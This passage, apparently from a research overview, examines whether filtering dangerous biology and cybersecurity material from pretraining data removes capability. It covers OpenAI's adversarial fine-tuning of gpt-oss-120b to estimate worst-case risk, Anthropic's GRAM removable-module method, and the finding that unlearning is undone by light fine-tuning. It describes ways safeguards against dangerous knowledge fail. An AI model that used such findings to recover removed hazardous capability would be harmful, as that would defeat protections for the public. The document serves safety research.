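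Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to estimate the most a skilled and well-funded person could make it do in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned models scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on the company's internal tests overall. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", a level of dangerous capability defined in its safety policy. Its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either subject, even after fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, this contributed to the decision to release the model.

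This is useful evidence for a release decision, but it is weak evidence about the effect of filtering. The fine-tuned model may have stayed below High because the filter removed important knowledge, or because a model of its size would have done so anyway. OpenAI compared it with o3 and with other companies' open-weight models, which differ from it in much more than filtering.

Comparison with other open-weight models weakly suggests that the filter did not leave a large gap. Before the fine-tuning, gpt-oss was not conspicuously behind them in biology, and on most of the biology tests at least one of them scored about as well as it did. After the fine-tuning, gpt-oss matched the best of them or was marginally ahead. However, better reasoning could have made up for missing knowledge. OpenAI also gave the model web browsing during the biology training, so it did not need to have every fact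 in its weights.

OpenAI tested whether the model would reach a fixed level of danger, called High, not whether it would catch up with an unfiltered model. A filtered model could match its unfiltered counterpart and still be below High, or it could reach High before catching up if the unfiltered model were even more dangerous.

### What other developers disclose

A company's statement that it filtered pretraining data for safety is not evidence that it removed a dangerous capability. Such statements are often general, and "safety filtering" can mean different things. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) refers to "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, meant to make harmful output less likely. The safety filtering described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and the model's developers left filters for individual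 harms to future work.

Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune that companies have the resources for this research but are "incredibly secretive" and avoid giving details of their pretraining because of competition and copyright.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a possible alternative to filtering that Anthropic worked on with the research company AE Studio. GRAM resembles Shilov and colleagues' SGTM, but it has a separate removable module for each of several domains. In one experiment, these domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language.

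Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as filtering out the domain's text did, and the two methods resisted later fine-tuning about equally well. After an unlearning method was used instead, a small amount of fine-tuning restored the capability. GRAM and filtering performed alike at all seven model sizes tested, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

The cybersecurity result does not necessarily conflict with Moonshot's, because the GRAM researchers measured how well the models predicted text, whereas Moonshot counted completed tasks. A model could become worse at predicting writing about security and still find flaws by reading code.

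If a model had removable modules, developers could also test it with and without a domain, a comparison that released models usually lack. But Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models, and it warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### Questions about an informal report

In an informal public post in 2026, an Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse explained why the company had decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had a relatively small effect, and broader filters gave mixed results. The employee thought that a filter strong enough to work would probably have to remove much of ordinary biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. The employee added that models were also getting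 better at finding information with tools.

If this is right, it fits the prerequisite account well. A model that keeps most of biology would have what it needs to work out or look up the missing part. But the post gave no figures, and one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* replied with a list of questions:

- How much did dangerous capabilities fall, compared with an unfiltered model, and how much did neighbouring knowledge fall?
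- Was the filter a simple list of words or a more careful system with several stages?
- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects?
- Were the tests like textbook exams, or did experts design them around realistic tasks?
- Did the company run these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

The third question matters because *Deep Ignorance* found that replacing the removed documents with ones on general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The answer would also indicate how many prerequisites the filtered models had kept.

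Other participants pointed out that Chen, Tucker and colleagues' 2025 report from Anthropic had given a more favourable impression of filtering, and asked what had changed. The two accounts may be compatible, because the modest drop in exam scores in that report may be too small to prevent misuse. One participant objected that several of the employee's reasons were predictions about what further research would find.

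One participant in the discussion thought filtering might become less effective as models improve, because more capable models might infer the missing material from what they still know. Another replied that there seemed to be no evidence for this. Moonshot's result is compatible with the idea, but the controlled experiments suggest the opposite. The gap between having a module and deleting it grew with model size in the GRAM experiments, and the effect of filtering grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's. Neither study went beyond 5 billion weights, and both measured how well models predict text, which may not show how well a much larger model could work out the removed material by reasoning.
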